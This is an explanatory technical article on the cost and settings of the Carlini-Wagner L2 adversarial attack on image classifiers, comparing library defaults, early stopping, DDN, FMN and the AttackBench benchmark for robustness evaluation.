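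The attack needs so many steps partly because the learning rate is only 0.01, and Adam initially moves each w by about the learning rate per step. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, and a black pixel starts at w ≈ −7.6 because the script shrinks pixel values very slightly to keep w finite. Reaching a brightness of 0.1, at w ≈ −1.1, takes hundreds of steps. A higher learning rate would be faster, but Carlini warns in the script's comments that it gives less accurate results. The starting value of c matters less, since the outer loop soon corrects it.

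The script also leaves out the published method's random starts and begins every run at the image itself. Gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum, so Carlini and Wagner describe running it from several random points near the original image, drawn from a ball whose radius is the smallest distance found so far. In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini (2018) estimated that random starts can reduce the distance by 10% and recommended at least ten of them, though he later marked this advice as out of date. Ten starts would take ten times as much computation.

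The other missing part is rounding pixels to whole brightness levels. Users noticed the consequences. Ecosyste.ms' *carlini/nn_robust_attacks issues and pull requests*, an index of activity in the original repository, lists an early question about why saving the images had damaged the perturbations.

### Why the search continues after a success

The L2 attack has to find a close adversarial example, and the first one it finds is rarely the closest, so it keeps searching after it succeeds. Once the image crosses the decision boundary, the distance term pulls it back towards the original, and when it crosses back, the margin loss pushes it out again. Over many steps, this moves the image along the boundary to a point nearer the original. After each success, the outer loop also tries a smaller c, in case the larger value made the image cross farther from the original than necessary.

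Some other attacks, including DeepFool, stop at the first adversarial example they find. The L0 attack in Carlini's *l0_attack.py* (2016) stops each inner search at its first valid solution because it uses the search only to decide which pixels it can restore to their original values. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.carlini_wagner*, a version of the L2 attack for a deep-learning framework, returns the first adversarial example it finds unless the user changes the "fast" setting. A mean distance measured with that version's default settings will probably be too large and make the model look more robust than it is.

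The reference script's early-stopping option is a more cautious way to save time. It compares the loss with its earlier value after every tenth of the permitted steps, here every 1,000, and ends the run if the loss has fallen by less than 0.01%. If the run for every value of c ended at the first opportunity, an image would need about 9,000 gradient evaluations instead of 90,000. But the check uses the summed loss of all the images processed together, so a few images that are still improving can keep the rest running.

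Versions of the code differ on whether early stopping is on. It is off in one lightly modified copy of the script. It is on in Perceptron Robustness Benchmark's *carlini wagner* and in Villalba's (2020) *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.carlini_wagner*, which otherwise keeps the reference settings for steps, learning rate and initial c. For the original repository, the best clue is a pull request (a proposed change to the code) that Ecosyste.ms lists under the title "Modified prev init value to avoid early breaking". The title suggests that early stopping was in use there and sometimes ended a run too soon.

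The modified copy shows how that could happen. At the first step, it compares the loss with a placeholder value of one million. Suppose a batch contains 100 images with margins of 10, and c has risen to 1,000 for all of them. The summed loss starts at 100 × 1,000 × 10, or one million, so with the switch on, the run would end after one step. The attack would then fail on the models that need a large c, and an evaluator could mistake the failure for robustness.

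### Counting gradient evaluations

Without early stopping, trying nine values of c for 10,000 steps each takes 90,000 gradient evaluations per image. MNIST and CIFAR-10 each have 10,000 test images, so attacking either full test set takes 9 × 10⁸ evaluations.

Carlini and Wagner published no timings, so estimating the hours requires assuming a speed. If one graphics processor (GPU) performs 10,000 gradient evaluations per second on a small network, the full test set takes 90,000 seconds, or 25 hours. A one-step attack, which needs one gradient evaluation per image, takes one second.

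The 25 hours cover one attack per image, either untargeted or aimed at a single wrong class. Carlini and Wagner preferred to attack every wrong class, which takes nine attacks per image when there are ten classes and would bring the total to more than nine days. ImageNet has 999 wrong classes for each image, so they sampled 100 targets per image instead. At the script's settings, attacking 1,000 images this way would still take 9 × 10⁹ gradient evaluations, each on a far larger network than the ones for MNIST.

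Carlini and Wagner's comparison of seven losses and three methods for keeping pixels in range also took a lot of computation. For each instance, they tried 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, so each combination of loss and method took 2 × 10⁸ evaluations over 1,000 instances. All 21 combinations took 4.2 × 10⁹ evaluations for random targets alone, which would take almost five days at the assumed speed.

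The script runs all 90,000 steps even on images that the model already misclassifies, which need no perturbation in an untargeted attack. Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 network misclassified about a fifth of its test images, so an untargeted run over the full set would spend about 5 of its 25 hours on such images. Checking each image first with one forward pass would avoid this work.

On the other hand, the 25-hour search produces the whole robustness curve. A fixed-budget attack with 1,000 steps would take about 17 minutes on the same test set but cover only one ε.

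### What batching saves

A GPU often takes little longer to process 100 small images in one pass than to process one. The attack code documented in *nn robust attacks* (Carlini, 2016) therefore has a batch size setting that runs several attacks in parallel. Each image in a batch keeps its own c and its own upper and lower limits, so the search can be bisecting for one image while it is still multiplying c by 10 for another. Carlini and Wagner ran hundreds of attacks at once and sped them up by a factor of 10 to 100.

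Batching doesn't change the number of gradient evaluations, but it reduces the average time each one takes. The assumed rate of 10,000 evaluations per second already includes this speedup. If batching makes evaluation 10 to 100 times faster, the same test set would take between 10 and 104 days without it.

Batching also cannot shorten the sequence of steps for each image, because each step starts from the result of the previous one, and each new c depends on whether the attack succeeded with the previous c. If a pass takes one millisecond, 90,000 passes take 90 seconds, regardless of how many images are in the batch.

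### What Carlini and Wagner reported about speed

Carlini and Wagner say an attack's running time matters because the attack could be too slow for a real attacker to use, or too slow for defenders who want to generate adversarial examples during training.

Carlini and Wagner dismiss the first concern, that the attack might be too slow for an attacker to use, because none of their attacks took longer than a few minutes on any one instance. An attacker who needs one altered image can wait that long. Carlini also argued in his 2018 recommendations that there is no realistic situation in which an attacker could run 10 or 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. The running time is mainly a problem for evaluators, who need thousands of images. At three minutes each, 10,000 images processed one after another would take almost three weeks.

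The attack is too slow to use in training. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so attacking each of them once would take 150 hours at the assumed speed. Carlini and Wagner trained their own networks for 50 passes over the data, and attacking every image on each pass would take more than 300 days. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019) also describes the attack as impractical for training because it needs so many iterations, and proposes a faster one.

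Carlini and Wagner say their L2 and L∞ attacks are typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones. The exception is iterative gradient sign, a forerunner of PGD, which is 10 times faster than their attacks. They did not give exact timings because they had parallelised only some of the attacks, which would have made the comparison unfair.

These ratios are smaller than the step counts suggest. Their version of FGSM searched for the smallest ε that worked, which takes one gradient evaluation and then one forward pass per ε. Even if it tried 256 values of ε, 90,000 gradient evaluations would be at least several hundred times as much work. Perhaps they compared shorter runs. A sample script in the same repository, *test_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016), attacks one MNIST digit towards all nine wrong labels in a single batch, with 1,000 steps per c. That takes 81,000 gradient evaluations for all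 nine targets, compared with 810,000 at the full setting.

Carlini and Wagner knew that most of the 10,000 steps achieved little. In 92% of cases, Adam came within 5% of the optimum in the first 1,000 steps, and they ran the other 9,000 "for completeness". At a single c, nine tenths of the cost therefore usually bought an improvement of at most 5%. (The optimum here is the best that Adam reaches at that c, which may be further away than the true nearest adversarial example.)

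In *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”*, Carlini (2022) called the attack very slow and too complicated. He estimated that Adam, the 10,000 steps, the search over c and the tanh substitution had each improved the results by roughly 5%. That seems high for tanh, since projection had done slightly better than tanh with the margin loss in the 2016 comparison. Carlini wrote that plain gradient descent without these refinements would have been a perfectly usable attack and easier to understand.

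### What the cost bought in 2016

The table compares the Carlini-Wagner attack with DeepFool, the strongest earlier L2 attack that Carlini and Wagner tested. It shows mean L2 distances, using the earlier results for the easiest wrong class on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and results for untargeted attacks on ImageNet. Both attacks succeeded on every image.

| Dataset | L2 attack | DeepFool | DeepFool ÷ L2 attack |
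|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 2.11 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 5.0 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.91 | 2.8 |

An evaluator who relied on DeepFool would have overestimated the CIFAR-10 network's average distance to an adversarial example by at least a factor of five. At an ε of 0.5, DeepFool would probably have failed on many images that had an adversarial example well inside the limit. Removing such a large error justified a slow attack, but a further 5% improvement from extra steps is a much weaker justification.

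Carlini and Wagner write that their L0 and L2 attacks found adversarial examples with 2 to 10 times less distortion than the best earlier attacks, but for L2 on MNIST the improvement was only a factor of 1.6. The CIFAR-10 means count images that the network already misclassified as having a distance of zero. Leaving those images out would raise the L2 attack's mean from 0.17 to roughly 0.21 and DeepFool's from 0.85 to about 1.06, but would not change the ratio between them.

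Unlike DeepFool, the attack can also aim for a chosen class. On ImageNet, the mean L2 distance was 0.96 for a random target and 2.22 for the hardest of the sampled targets. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so a distance of 2.22 means a typical change of 0.004 per value, about one brightness level out of 255.

### Testing on a subset

Researchers usually limit the attack's computation by running it on fewer images. Carlini and Wagner used the first 1,000 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 1,000 photographs from ImageNet. *ZOO Attack*, the code for an attack that estimates gradients from a model's outputs, includes an example that runs the Carlini-Wagner attack on 200 MNIST images with nine values of c. In 2018 Carlini suggested checking about a hundred images when a test needs several hundred thousand random samples per image.

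A subset introduces sampling error. If a share p of n randomly chosen images remains correctly classified, the 95% margin of error is approximately

±1.96 × √( p(1 − p)/n )

The table uses p = 50%, where the error is largest. The times are again based on 10,000 gradient evaluations per second and one attack per image.

| Images | Gradient evaluations | Time | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 × 10⁶ | 15 minutes | ±9.8 points |
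| 200 | 1.8 × 10⁷ | 30 minutes | ±6.9 points |
| 1,000 | 9 × 10⁷ | 2.5 hours | ±3.1 points |
| 10,000 | 9 × 10⁸ | 25 hours | ±1.0 point |

Running time grows in proportion to the number of images, while the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of that number. Going from 1,000 images to 10,000 adds more than 22 hours and narrows the margin by about two percentage points. Even the full test set has a margin of error, because it is a sample of the images the model might be given. When robust accuracy is near 0% or 100%, fewer images are needed for the same margin. At 10%, the margin is ±5.9 points for 100 images and ±1.9 for 1,000.

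For most purposes, it is better to attack 1,000 images thoroughly than 10,000 badly, because a weak attack can cause far more error than sampling does. Uesato and colleagues found a drop of more than 65 points in one CIFAR-10 defence, over six times the margin of error for a sample of 100.

If an evaluator compares two models on separate random samples of 100 images each, the margin on the difference is about ±14 points, too wide to separate most defences. Using the same 100 images for both is better, because images that are easy or hard for both models cancel out. Suppose the first model withstands the attack on 10 images where the second fails, and the second withstands it on 2 where the first fails. The difference is 8 points with a margin of about ±6.6, so the first model is probably more robust. With separate samples, an 8-point difference would be within the margin.

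The choice of images also affects what the result means. The first 1,000 images in a file are a fair sample only if the file is in random order. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner attacked only images that the network had classified correctly, because counting its many ordinary errors would have made the attack look better than it was. That is sensible for measuring an attack, but robust accuracy must also count the ordinary errors. If a model classifies 80% of its test images correctly and withstands the attack on half of those, its robust accuracy is 40%.

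## Versions that use fewer steps

The reference script uses 90,000 gradient evaluations per image because it tries nine values of the penalty constant c and takes 10,000 Adam steps for each. To reduce this number, an evaluator can try fewer values, take fewer steps, make the steps larger, or end each run once it seems to have converged. Each of these changes can make the attack fail on an image that has an adversarial example nearby, or find one that is farther away than necessary.

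Failing to find an adversarial example distorts the results more than finding one that is too far away. Suppose the nearest adversarial example is at distance 0.5. An attack that finds one at 0.9 instead overstates robust accuracy for ε between 0.5 and 0.9, while an attack that finds none overstates it at every ε from 0.5 upwards. A mean distance over successful attacks does not show this error, as happened in the 2016 comparison of losses.

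### Fixing c, or trying fewer values

Running Adam for a single value of c saves eight ninths of the work, but someone has to choose the value. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Hafemann et al., 2019) plots the best c for each image in a nine-value search on MNIST. The values ranged from about 0.0005 to 32. Networks trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training, often needed the higher values.

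The two-pixel linear example suggests why. There the smallest sufficient c is 2u/‖g‖² and the distance to the boundary is d = u/‖g‖, so

c = 2d²/u

For the same margin, doubling the distance to the boundary quadruples the c required. In the example, u = 4 and d = 0.8 give c = 0.32. If adversarial training moved the boundary out to 1.6 and left the margin at 4, the attack would need a c of 1.28. With c fixed at 1, it would succeed on the first network and fail on the second, however many steps it took. A fixed c therefore sets a hidden limit on distance, which here is √(cu/2) = 1.41. The attack fails most often on the models that are hardest to attack, which makes them look more robust than they are.

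The hidden limit also depends on the scale of the logits. If the logits are a tenth as large, the sufficient c in the example rises from 0.32 to 3.2, so an attack with c fixed at 1 fails and the network appears robust.

A shorter search avoids many of these failures, but it is safer to drop the final refinements than to reduce the range. The reference rule multiplies c by 10 until the attack succeeds, so nine values starting at 0.001 can reach 100,000. Four values starting at 0.01 can reach only 10, which is too low for the MNIST images that need 32. In the linear example, a search from 0.01 tries 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 0.55, and a fifth value would be 0.325, within 2% of the threshold. Leaving out that fifth value probably makes little difference, since a c slightly above the threshold does no harm in the linear case.

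### Fewer steps, and larger ones

Most runs of 10,000 steps come close to their final result within the first 1,000. The effect of using fewer than 1,000 steps depends on the images, because the attack optimises w instead of the pixels.

On MNIST, a black pixel needs about 615 steps to reach a brightness of 0.1 at the usual learning rate of 0.01, so a run of 50 or 100 steps leaves the background black and will often fail. A larger learning rate solves this. When Rony and colleagues tuned the attack for short runs, the best learning rate on MNIST was 0.1 for 100 steps and 0.5 for 25. Either setting lets w move by at least 10, more than enough to turn a black pixel grey.

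Photographs have the opposite problem. Adam's first step changes every w by almost exactly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. With a learning rate of 0.01, a mid-grey value changes by 0.005. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change by that much, the perturbation has an L2 norm of 0.28, almost twice the mean of 0.15 that the full attack found in the same tests. For the 268,203 values of an ImageNet photograph, the norm is 2.6, more than five times the full attack's 0.47. Both estimates are somewhat too high because darker and lighter pixels change less. The attack therefore probably crosses the boundary within a few steps and uses the rest to move back towards the original. A short run ends before the attack has moved back far enough, and a larger learning rate increases the distance it has to cover.

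On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the best learning rate for short runs was 0.01, the lowest value Rony and colleagues tried. A lower rate might have done better, so their results may understate what a short Carlini-Wagner attack can achieve.

They divided a budget of 100 gradient evaluations per image in two ways, using either one value of c with 100 steps or four values with 25 steps each. The table gives the success rate and the mean L2 distance of the successful attacks, for the hardest target of each image. The ImageNet figures for the full attack are the ones Carlini and Wagner reported.

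| Values of c × steps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 31.7%, 2.61 | 95.8%, 0.42 | 66.2%, 2.30 |
| 4 × 25 | 69.9%, 5.01 | 98.7%, 0.51 | 80.6%, 8.73 |
| 9 × 10,000 | 100%, 2.54 | 100%, 0.39 | 100%, 2.22 |

With a fixed c, the attack failed on more than two thirds of the MNIST images, but its mean distance was within 3% of the full attack's, so it would look almost as good if judged by distance alone. The four-value search failed less often, but its adversarial examples were twice as far away on MNIST and four times as far on ImageNet.

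### Early stopping

Early stopping is meant to end only the runs that have stopped improving. The L2 attack in AdverTorch, an attack library, checks the loss every 1,000 steps and ends the run unless the loss has fallen by at least one part in a million (Royal Bank of Canada, *carlini_wagner.py*).

In the 2019 tests, the full attack stopped early and used an average of 54,007 gradient evaluations per image on MNIST, 36,009 on CIFAR-10 and 21,309 on ImageNet, instead of 90,000. It still succeeded on every image in all three untargeted tests.

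The AdverTorch code has the same flaw as the copy of the reference script described earlier, and its early stopping is on by default. A minority of resistant images can stop the run for a whole batch. If 100 images out of 1,000 still have margins of 10 when their c reaches 1,000, the run ends after one step for all 1,000. The code then multiplies c by 10 for the resistant images, which makes the next loss even larger, so the remaining two runs also end after one step. The attack fails on the resistant images, and the other 900 lose the last third of their search.

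### Default settings in attack libraries

Most researchers call the attack from a library, often with the settings its developers chose. The table lists the defaults for Foolbox, Torchattacks, ARES, AdverTorch and Perceptron Robustness Benchmark. Torchattacks is for the PyTorch framework, and the Carlini-Wagner version in ARES is set up for 1,000 classes by default. The values in the last column are maximums, since early stopping can reduce them.

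| Version | Values of c | Steps per value | Learning rate | First c | Gradient evaluations per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference script | 9 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 90,000 |
| Foolbox | 9 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 90,000 |
| AdverTorch | 9 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 90,000 |
| Perceptron | 5 | 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 5,000 |
| ARES | 4 | 200 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 800 |
| Torchattacks | 1 | 50 | 0.01 | 1 | 50 |

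The version in MindSpore also uses five values of c and 1,000 steps for each. Two papers can therefore both report "the Carlini-Wagner attack with default settings" even though one used 1,800 times as much computation as the other. At 10,000 gradient evaluations per second, a test set of 10,000 images takes 50 seconds with the Torchattacks defaults and 25 hours with the Foolbox defaults.

Early stopping works differently across libraries. Foolbox's documentation describes it as ending a run at the first adversarial example, whereas AdverTorch checks whether the loss is still falling. Stopping at the first adversarial example is more likely to return one that is farther from the original input than necessary.

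The Torchattacks version leaves out the search over c because, according to a note in its code, the search takes too long. It checks the batch's total loss every five steps, and if the loss has risen, it stops the attack for every image in the batch. It also leaves out the slight shrinking of pixel values that keeps w finite in the reference script. Exactly black and exactly white pixels therefore start at w = −∞ and w = +∞, where tanh is flat and the gradient is zero, so the attack can't change them. On an MNIST digit, it can change only the grey pixels, most of which are at the edges of the strokes.

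Defaults also change between releases. An older copy of the Torchattacks code on Snyk's *How to use torchattacks* sets c to 0.0001. In the linear example, that value would reduce the margin from 4 to 3.999. The current code uses c = 1 but still includes a warning that the default c rarely produces adversarial images and that users should try a higher one, "like 1". If a paper names only the library, readers can't tell which attack it ran. They need the number of values of c, the number of steps, the learning rate and the library version, as well as the success rate next to any mean distance.

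### Decoupled direction and norm

Rony and colleagues removed c altogether. Their attack, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), keeps the length of the perturbation as a separate number ε, and adjusts it after each step according to whether the current image fools the network. In its untargeted form, each step does the following:

δ ← δ + α · ∇L/‖∇L‖

ε ← 0.95·ε if the current image fools the network, otherwise 1.05·ε

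x′ ← clip( x + ε · δ/‖δ‖ )

Here L is the cross-entropy of the true label, and α is a step size that shrinks from 1 to 0.01 during the attack. The first line sets a direction, the second sets a distance from the original image, and the third places the new image at that distance and clips its pixels to the valid range. The attack returns the closest adversarial example it found.

In the linear example, the gradient points straight at the nearest boundary point, so only the length of the perturbation has to change. It starts at 1 and rises to 1.05 after the first step, because the original image does not fool the network. It then shrinks by 5% per step until it reaches 0.772, which is too short. After that, it alternates between the two sides of the boundary. Each pair of one increase and one decrease multiplies the length by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so the successful lengths move closer to the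 true distance of 0.8. The best result after 20 steps is 0.8004, while the Carlini-Wagner search would still be on its first value of c.

DDN uses only the gradient's direction, so the tiny cross-entropy gradients of a confident network do not slow it down. If rounding makes the gradient exactly zero, as on defensively distilled networks, it has no direction, and DDN would need a different loss.

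DDN cannot be shortened indefinitely either. Because ε changes by only 5% per step, it stays between 0.66 and 1.63 over ten steps. Older Foolbox documentation gives ten steps as the default for DDN, and the current default is 100. On CIFAR-10, where DDN with 100 steps found a mean distance of 0.15, the ten-step version would have overstated the distance at least fourfold unless clipping shortened the perturbation. Rony and colleagues chose the 5% rate so that 100 steps could bring ε down to about the size of the smallest possible change to a stored image, which is one brightness level in one pixel.

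### The fast minimum-norm attack

The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), which Pintor (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, introduced, also adjusts a limit on the perturbation as it goes. It differs from DDN mainly in how it sets the limit before its first success. Instead of raising ε by a fixed percentage, it estimates the distance to the boundary by treating the network as linear:

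ε = ‖δ‖ + u/‖g‖

This adds the remaining distance, the margin divided by the length of its gradient, to the distance already covered. In the linear example, the first estimate is 4/5 = 0.8, which is exact. On a real network, the estimate improves as the image approaches the boundary.

*HO-FMN* (2024), which proposes a way to tune the attack's settings, describes how the two parts alternate. The attack starts with no perturbation and an infinite limit, so its first move is unrestricted. In each iteration, one part moves the image towards misclassification within the current limit, and the other lowers the limit while the image remains adversarial.

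DDN works only with the L2 norm, while FMN also works with L0, L1 and L∞ by measuring the perturbation and the gradient in suitable norms. Pintor reports that FMN found smaller perturbations than existing attacks in those three norms and took less time. For L2, Pintor claims only that FMN performed about as well as the best attacks, which by then included DDN.

### The 2019 comparison

Rony and colleagues compared DDN with the Carlini-Wagner attack on 1,000 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using one GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. They tuned the short Carlini-Wagner attacks for each dataset but used the same DDN settings throughout. The table shows the success rate, mean L2 distance and total time per 1,000 images for the untargeted attacks.

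| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, 4 × 25 | 100%, 1.74, 1.7 s | 100%, 0.192, 3.0 s | 100%, 1.58, 6.3 min |
| Carlini-Wagner, 1 × 100 | 99.4%, 1.59, 1.7 s | 99.8%, 0.173, 4.6 s | 100%, 0.99, 4.8 min |
| Carlini-Wagner, 9 × 10,000 | 100%, 1.40, 14 min | 100%, 0.154, 30 min | 100%, 0.47, 35.5 h |
| DDN, 100 steps | 100%, 1.46, 1.5 s | 100%, 0.150, 4.7 s | 99.6%, 0.38, 9.9 min |
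| DDN, 300 steps | 100%, 1.44, 4.5 s | 100%, 0.149, 14 s | 100%, 0.37, 30 min |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 100%, 1.42, 15 s | 100%, 0.148, 48 s | 100%, 0.36, 99 min |

With 100 gradient evaluations, DDN found closer adversarial examples than either short Carlini-Wagner attack on all three datasets. It came within 5% of the full attack on MNIST and slightly beat it on CIFAR-10, taking less than 1/300 of the time.

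The ImageNet result needs more caution. Rony and colleagues measured a mean distance of 0.47 for the full Carlini-Wagner attack, but Carlini and Wagner had reported 0.32 for untargeted attacks on a similar sample of 1,000 photographs, which is also lower than DDN's 0.36. Rony and colleagues had rewritten the attack for PyTorch and turned on early stopping, so it used less than a quarter of the permitted evaluations and may have stopped too soon. The samples were also different. For targeted attacks, Rony and colleagues compared DDN with Carlini and Wagner's original figures. DDN with 1,000 steps did better, with a mean distance of 0.84 compared with 0.96 for an average target, and 1.22 compared with 2.22 for the hardest.

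DeepFool also looked much stronger than it had in 2016. On CIFAR-10, its mean distance had been five times that of the Carlini-Wagner attack, but in 2019 it was only 16% larger on a network with the same architecture. On a wide residual network for CIFAR-10, it was still almost four times as large. At least part of the large gap in 2016 may therefore have come from the version of DeepFool or the particular network.

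Based on these times, the card performed about 63,000 gradient evaluations per second on the MNIST network, 20,000 on the CIFAR-10 network and 167 on the ImageNet network. Without early stopping, the full search over 10,000 images would take about 4 hours on MNIST, 12 hours on CIFAR-10 and two months on ImageNet.

DDN was also fast enough for adversarial training. Rony and colleagues trained an MNIST network for 50 passes over the data and attacked the training images with 100 steps of DDN on each pass. That takes 3 × 10⁸ gradient evaluations, or about 8 hours at 10,000 per second, while the reference Carlini-Wagner attack would need more than 300 days. They then ran three attacks on the trained network and kept the smallest perturbation for each image. At an L2 limit of 1.5, the trained network's accuracy was 87.2%, compared with 40.8% for an ordinary network.

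### AttackBench

Each of these comparisons used its own models, code and budget. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to hold all three constant. They ran the attacks on the full CIFAR-10 test set with five models and on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with four. Each attack was allowed 2,000 passes per image, counting both forward and backward passes, so an ordinary gradient attack gets 1,000 steps.

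AttackBench leaves the attack's code unchanged and enforces the budget by wrapping the model. The wrapper counts the passes and, after the 2,000th, returns a correct prediction and a gradient of zero, so further steps achieve nothing. It also saves the closest adversarial example the attack has produced, because some implementations return the last image instead of the best. Most versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack would have exceeded the budget many times over with their default settings, so Cinà and colleagues shortened the search over c and reduced the number of steps to fit.

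For each image, the smallest distance that any of the attacks finds becomes the best known result. The benchmark then compares each attack's robustness-perturbation curve with the curve for these best distances:

optimality = (ρ·ε₀ − A) / (ρ·ε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the model's accuracy without an attack, and ε₀ is the smallest ε at which the best known results bring accuracy to zero. A is the area under the attack's curve from 0 to ε₀, and A* is the area under the best known curve. An attack that matches the best result on every image scores 100%, and one that finds no adversarial examples within ε₀ scores 0%.

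For example, the best distances for the earlier set of five images are 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4. Accuracy without an attack is 0.8 and ε₀ is 1.4, so ρ·ε₀ is 1.12. The area under a curve up to ε₀ equals the mean distance, with any distance above ε₀ counted as ε₀, so A* is 0.62. An attack that finds 0.6 and 1.2 in place of 0.5 and 0.9 has an area of 0.70 and an optimality of 0.42/0.50, or 84%. An attack that fails completely on the image at 0.9 but finds the best distance for the others scores 80%. Failures on hard images therefore lower the score little, so the success rate has to be read alongside it.

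The next table shows five versions of the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack on three of the CIFAR-10 models. AdvLib is short for Adversarial Library, and ART for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Each cell gives the success rate with no limit on distance, followed by optimality. The last column averages optimality over all five models.

| Version | No defence | Adversarially trained | Obfuscated gradients | Average |
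|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 100%, 96.0% | 99.9%, 94.4% | 94.8%, 79.0% | 81.8% |
| Foolbox | 100%, 95.8% | 100%, 94.4% | 99.3%, 67.3% | 78.6% |
| CleverHans | 100%, 95.5% | 99.2%, 95.5% | 59.8%, 61.2% | 78.3% |
| ART | 99.5%, 84.8% | 61.2%, 68.8% | 36.9%, 58.0% | 69.4% |
| Torchattacks | 100%, 65.3% | 72.9%, 84.4% | 51.4%, 69.3% | 64.8% |
| DDN (Foolbox) | 100%, 98.0% | 100%, 96.6% | 100%, 83.2% | 92.9% |
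| FMN (AdvLib) | 99.6%, 97.5% | 100%, 96.4% | 100%, 81.2% | 90.8% |

On the undefended model, the three best versions came within about 2.5 points of DDN with at most 1,000 steps, a ninetieth of the reference budget. For a model of this kind, most of the other 89,000 evaluations are hard to justify. (The best known results come from attacks with the same limited budget, however, so a full search might have found still closer examples.)

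The versions differ much more on the defended models. With no limit on distance, an attack can turn an image into a picture of something else, so a success rate below 100% indicates a failure of the attack. ART's version failed on 38.8% of images when attacking the adversarially trained model. An evaluator who relied on it would measure a robust accuracy of at least 38.8%, however large ε was.

The difference between the two libraries is even larger on the model with obfuscated gradients, a defence that makes gradients less useful to attackers. One attack in the benchmark computed no gradients and still scored 34.5% on this model, evidently because the model misclassifies that many images without any perturbation. ART's Carlini-Wagner attack scored 36.9%, so it found new adversarial examples for only 2.4% of the images. Foolbox's version scored 99.3%, which means the model has almost no protection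 against it at large distances.

Cinà and colleagues don't explain each of these gaps, but they point out that some implementations compute the gradients of the two logits separately, which takes two backward passes instead of one. ART's version used about three backward passes for every forward pass, so it ran out of budget after roughly 480 forward passes. The Torchattacks results are consistent with the weaknesses of its settings. On the undefended model, its version stopped after an average of 201 steps and found adversarial examples at larger distances than necessary. On the adversarially trained model, it failed on more than a quarter of the images, as expected with a fixed c.

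Other attacks show similar differences. APGD is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Under the L1 norm on CIFAR-10, the original code scored 90.9% and ART's version about 26%, because ART restarts the attack five times by default, which used up its budget. Under the L2 norm on ImageNet, the original scored 36.2% and AdvLib's version 95.9%. The original used cross-entropy, while AdvLib used a loss based on differences between logits. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) advises auditing an implementation before using it to evaluate a model. An easy first test is to check that the attack reaches a 100% success rate with no limit on distance.

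Some of the optimality scores don't fit the definition. The Torchattacks version of APGD, which computed no gradients, should have scored zero, but its L2 scores on the five models range from 56% to 71%. Scores are therefore hard to interpret for attacks that often fail, including the ART and Torchattacks versions in the last two model columns. The comparison between DDN, FMN and the better Carlini-Wagner versions on the first two models doesn't depend on such scores.

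DDN ranked first among L2 attacks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which supports the 2019 result, this time using newer models and the same budget for every attack. Rony and Pintor, who worked on DDN and FMN, also worked on AttackBench, though its code is public and anyone can add an attack. No attack reached 100% on average, so combining attacks still finds closer examples. Rony and colleagues had seen the same on an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks. At an L2 limit of 1.5, the network's accuracy was 73.0% under the full Carlini-Wagner attack and 69.9% under DDN with 1,000 steps. When they kept the best result for each image from those two attacks and DeepFool, accuracy fell to 67.3%.

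## The Carlini-Wagner loss inside attacks with a fixed limit

Recent papers often include tables of accuracy under FGSM, PGD and "CW" at the same ε. The L2 attack has no ε and produces a distance for each image, so "CW" in these tables usually means PGD with Carlini and Wagner's margin loss in place of cross-entropy.

### PGD with the margin loss

The untargeted version under an L∞ limit repeats one update:

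xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ − α · sign(∇ₓu(xᵗ)) ), where u = Z_y − max{ Z_i : i ≠ y }

The step size α and the projection Π are the same as in ordinary PGD. The step has a minus sign because the image becomes adversarial when the margin u falls below zero. Some programs equivalently maximise −u. The floor at −κ hardly matters here because with κ = 0 the gradient vanishes only once the image fools the network, and a fixed-budget attack only has to fool the network.

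| Part | L2 attack | PGD with the margin loss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | margin loss on logits | margin loss on logits |
| Distance term | squared L2 norm | none |
| Penalty constant c | searched for each image | none |
| Limit on the perturbation | none | ε, usually in L∞ |
| Pixel range | tanh substitution | clipping |
| Step | Adam | fixed size, sign of the gradient |
| Result for each image | a distance | success or failure |

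Removing the distance term eliminates most of the computation. There is no longer a c to search for, so one run replaces nine. With 20 steps, attacking a test set of 10,000 images takes 200,000 gradient evaluations, or 20 seconds at the speed assumed earlier, compared with 25 hours for the reference search.

The change of norm can matter as much as the missing search. In the two-pixel linear example, the margin is 4 − 3δ₁ − 4δ₂ and both pixels have to rise. With a step size of 0.15 and an ε of 0.6, PGD raises both pixels equally, and the margin falls from 4 to 2.95, 1.9, 0.85 and −0.2, so the attack succeeds at (0.6, 0.6). The L2 attack would find (0.48, 0.64), which is closer in Euclidean distance but changes the second pixel by more than 0.6. Anyone who ran the L2 attack and then discarded results outside the L∞ limit would record a failure, even though an adversarial example exists within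 the limit.

### What the label "CW" covers

*Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (Vivek and Babu, 2020) calls PGD with the margin loss "PGD-CW" and uses "C&W" only for the search for the smallest L2 perturbation. Other papers use "CW" for either attack.

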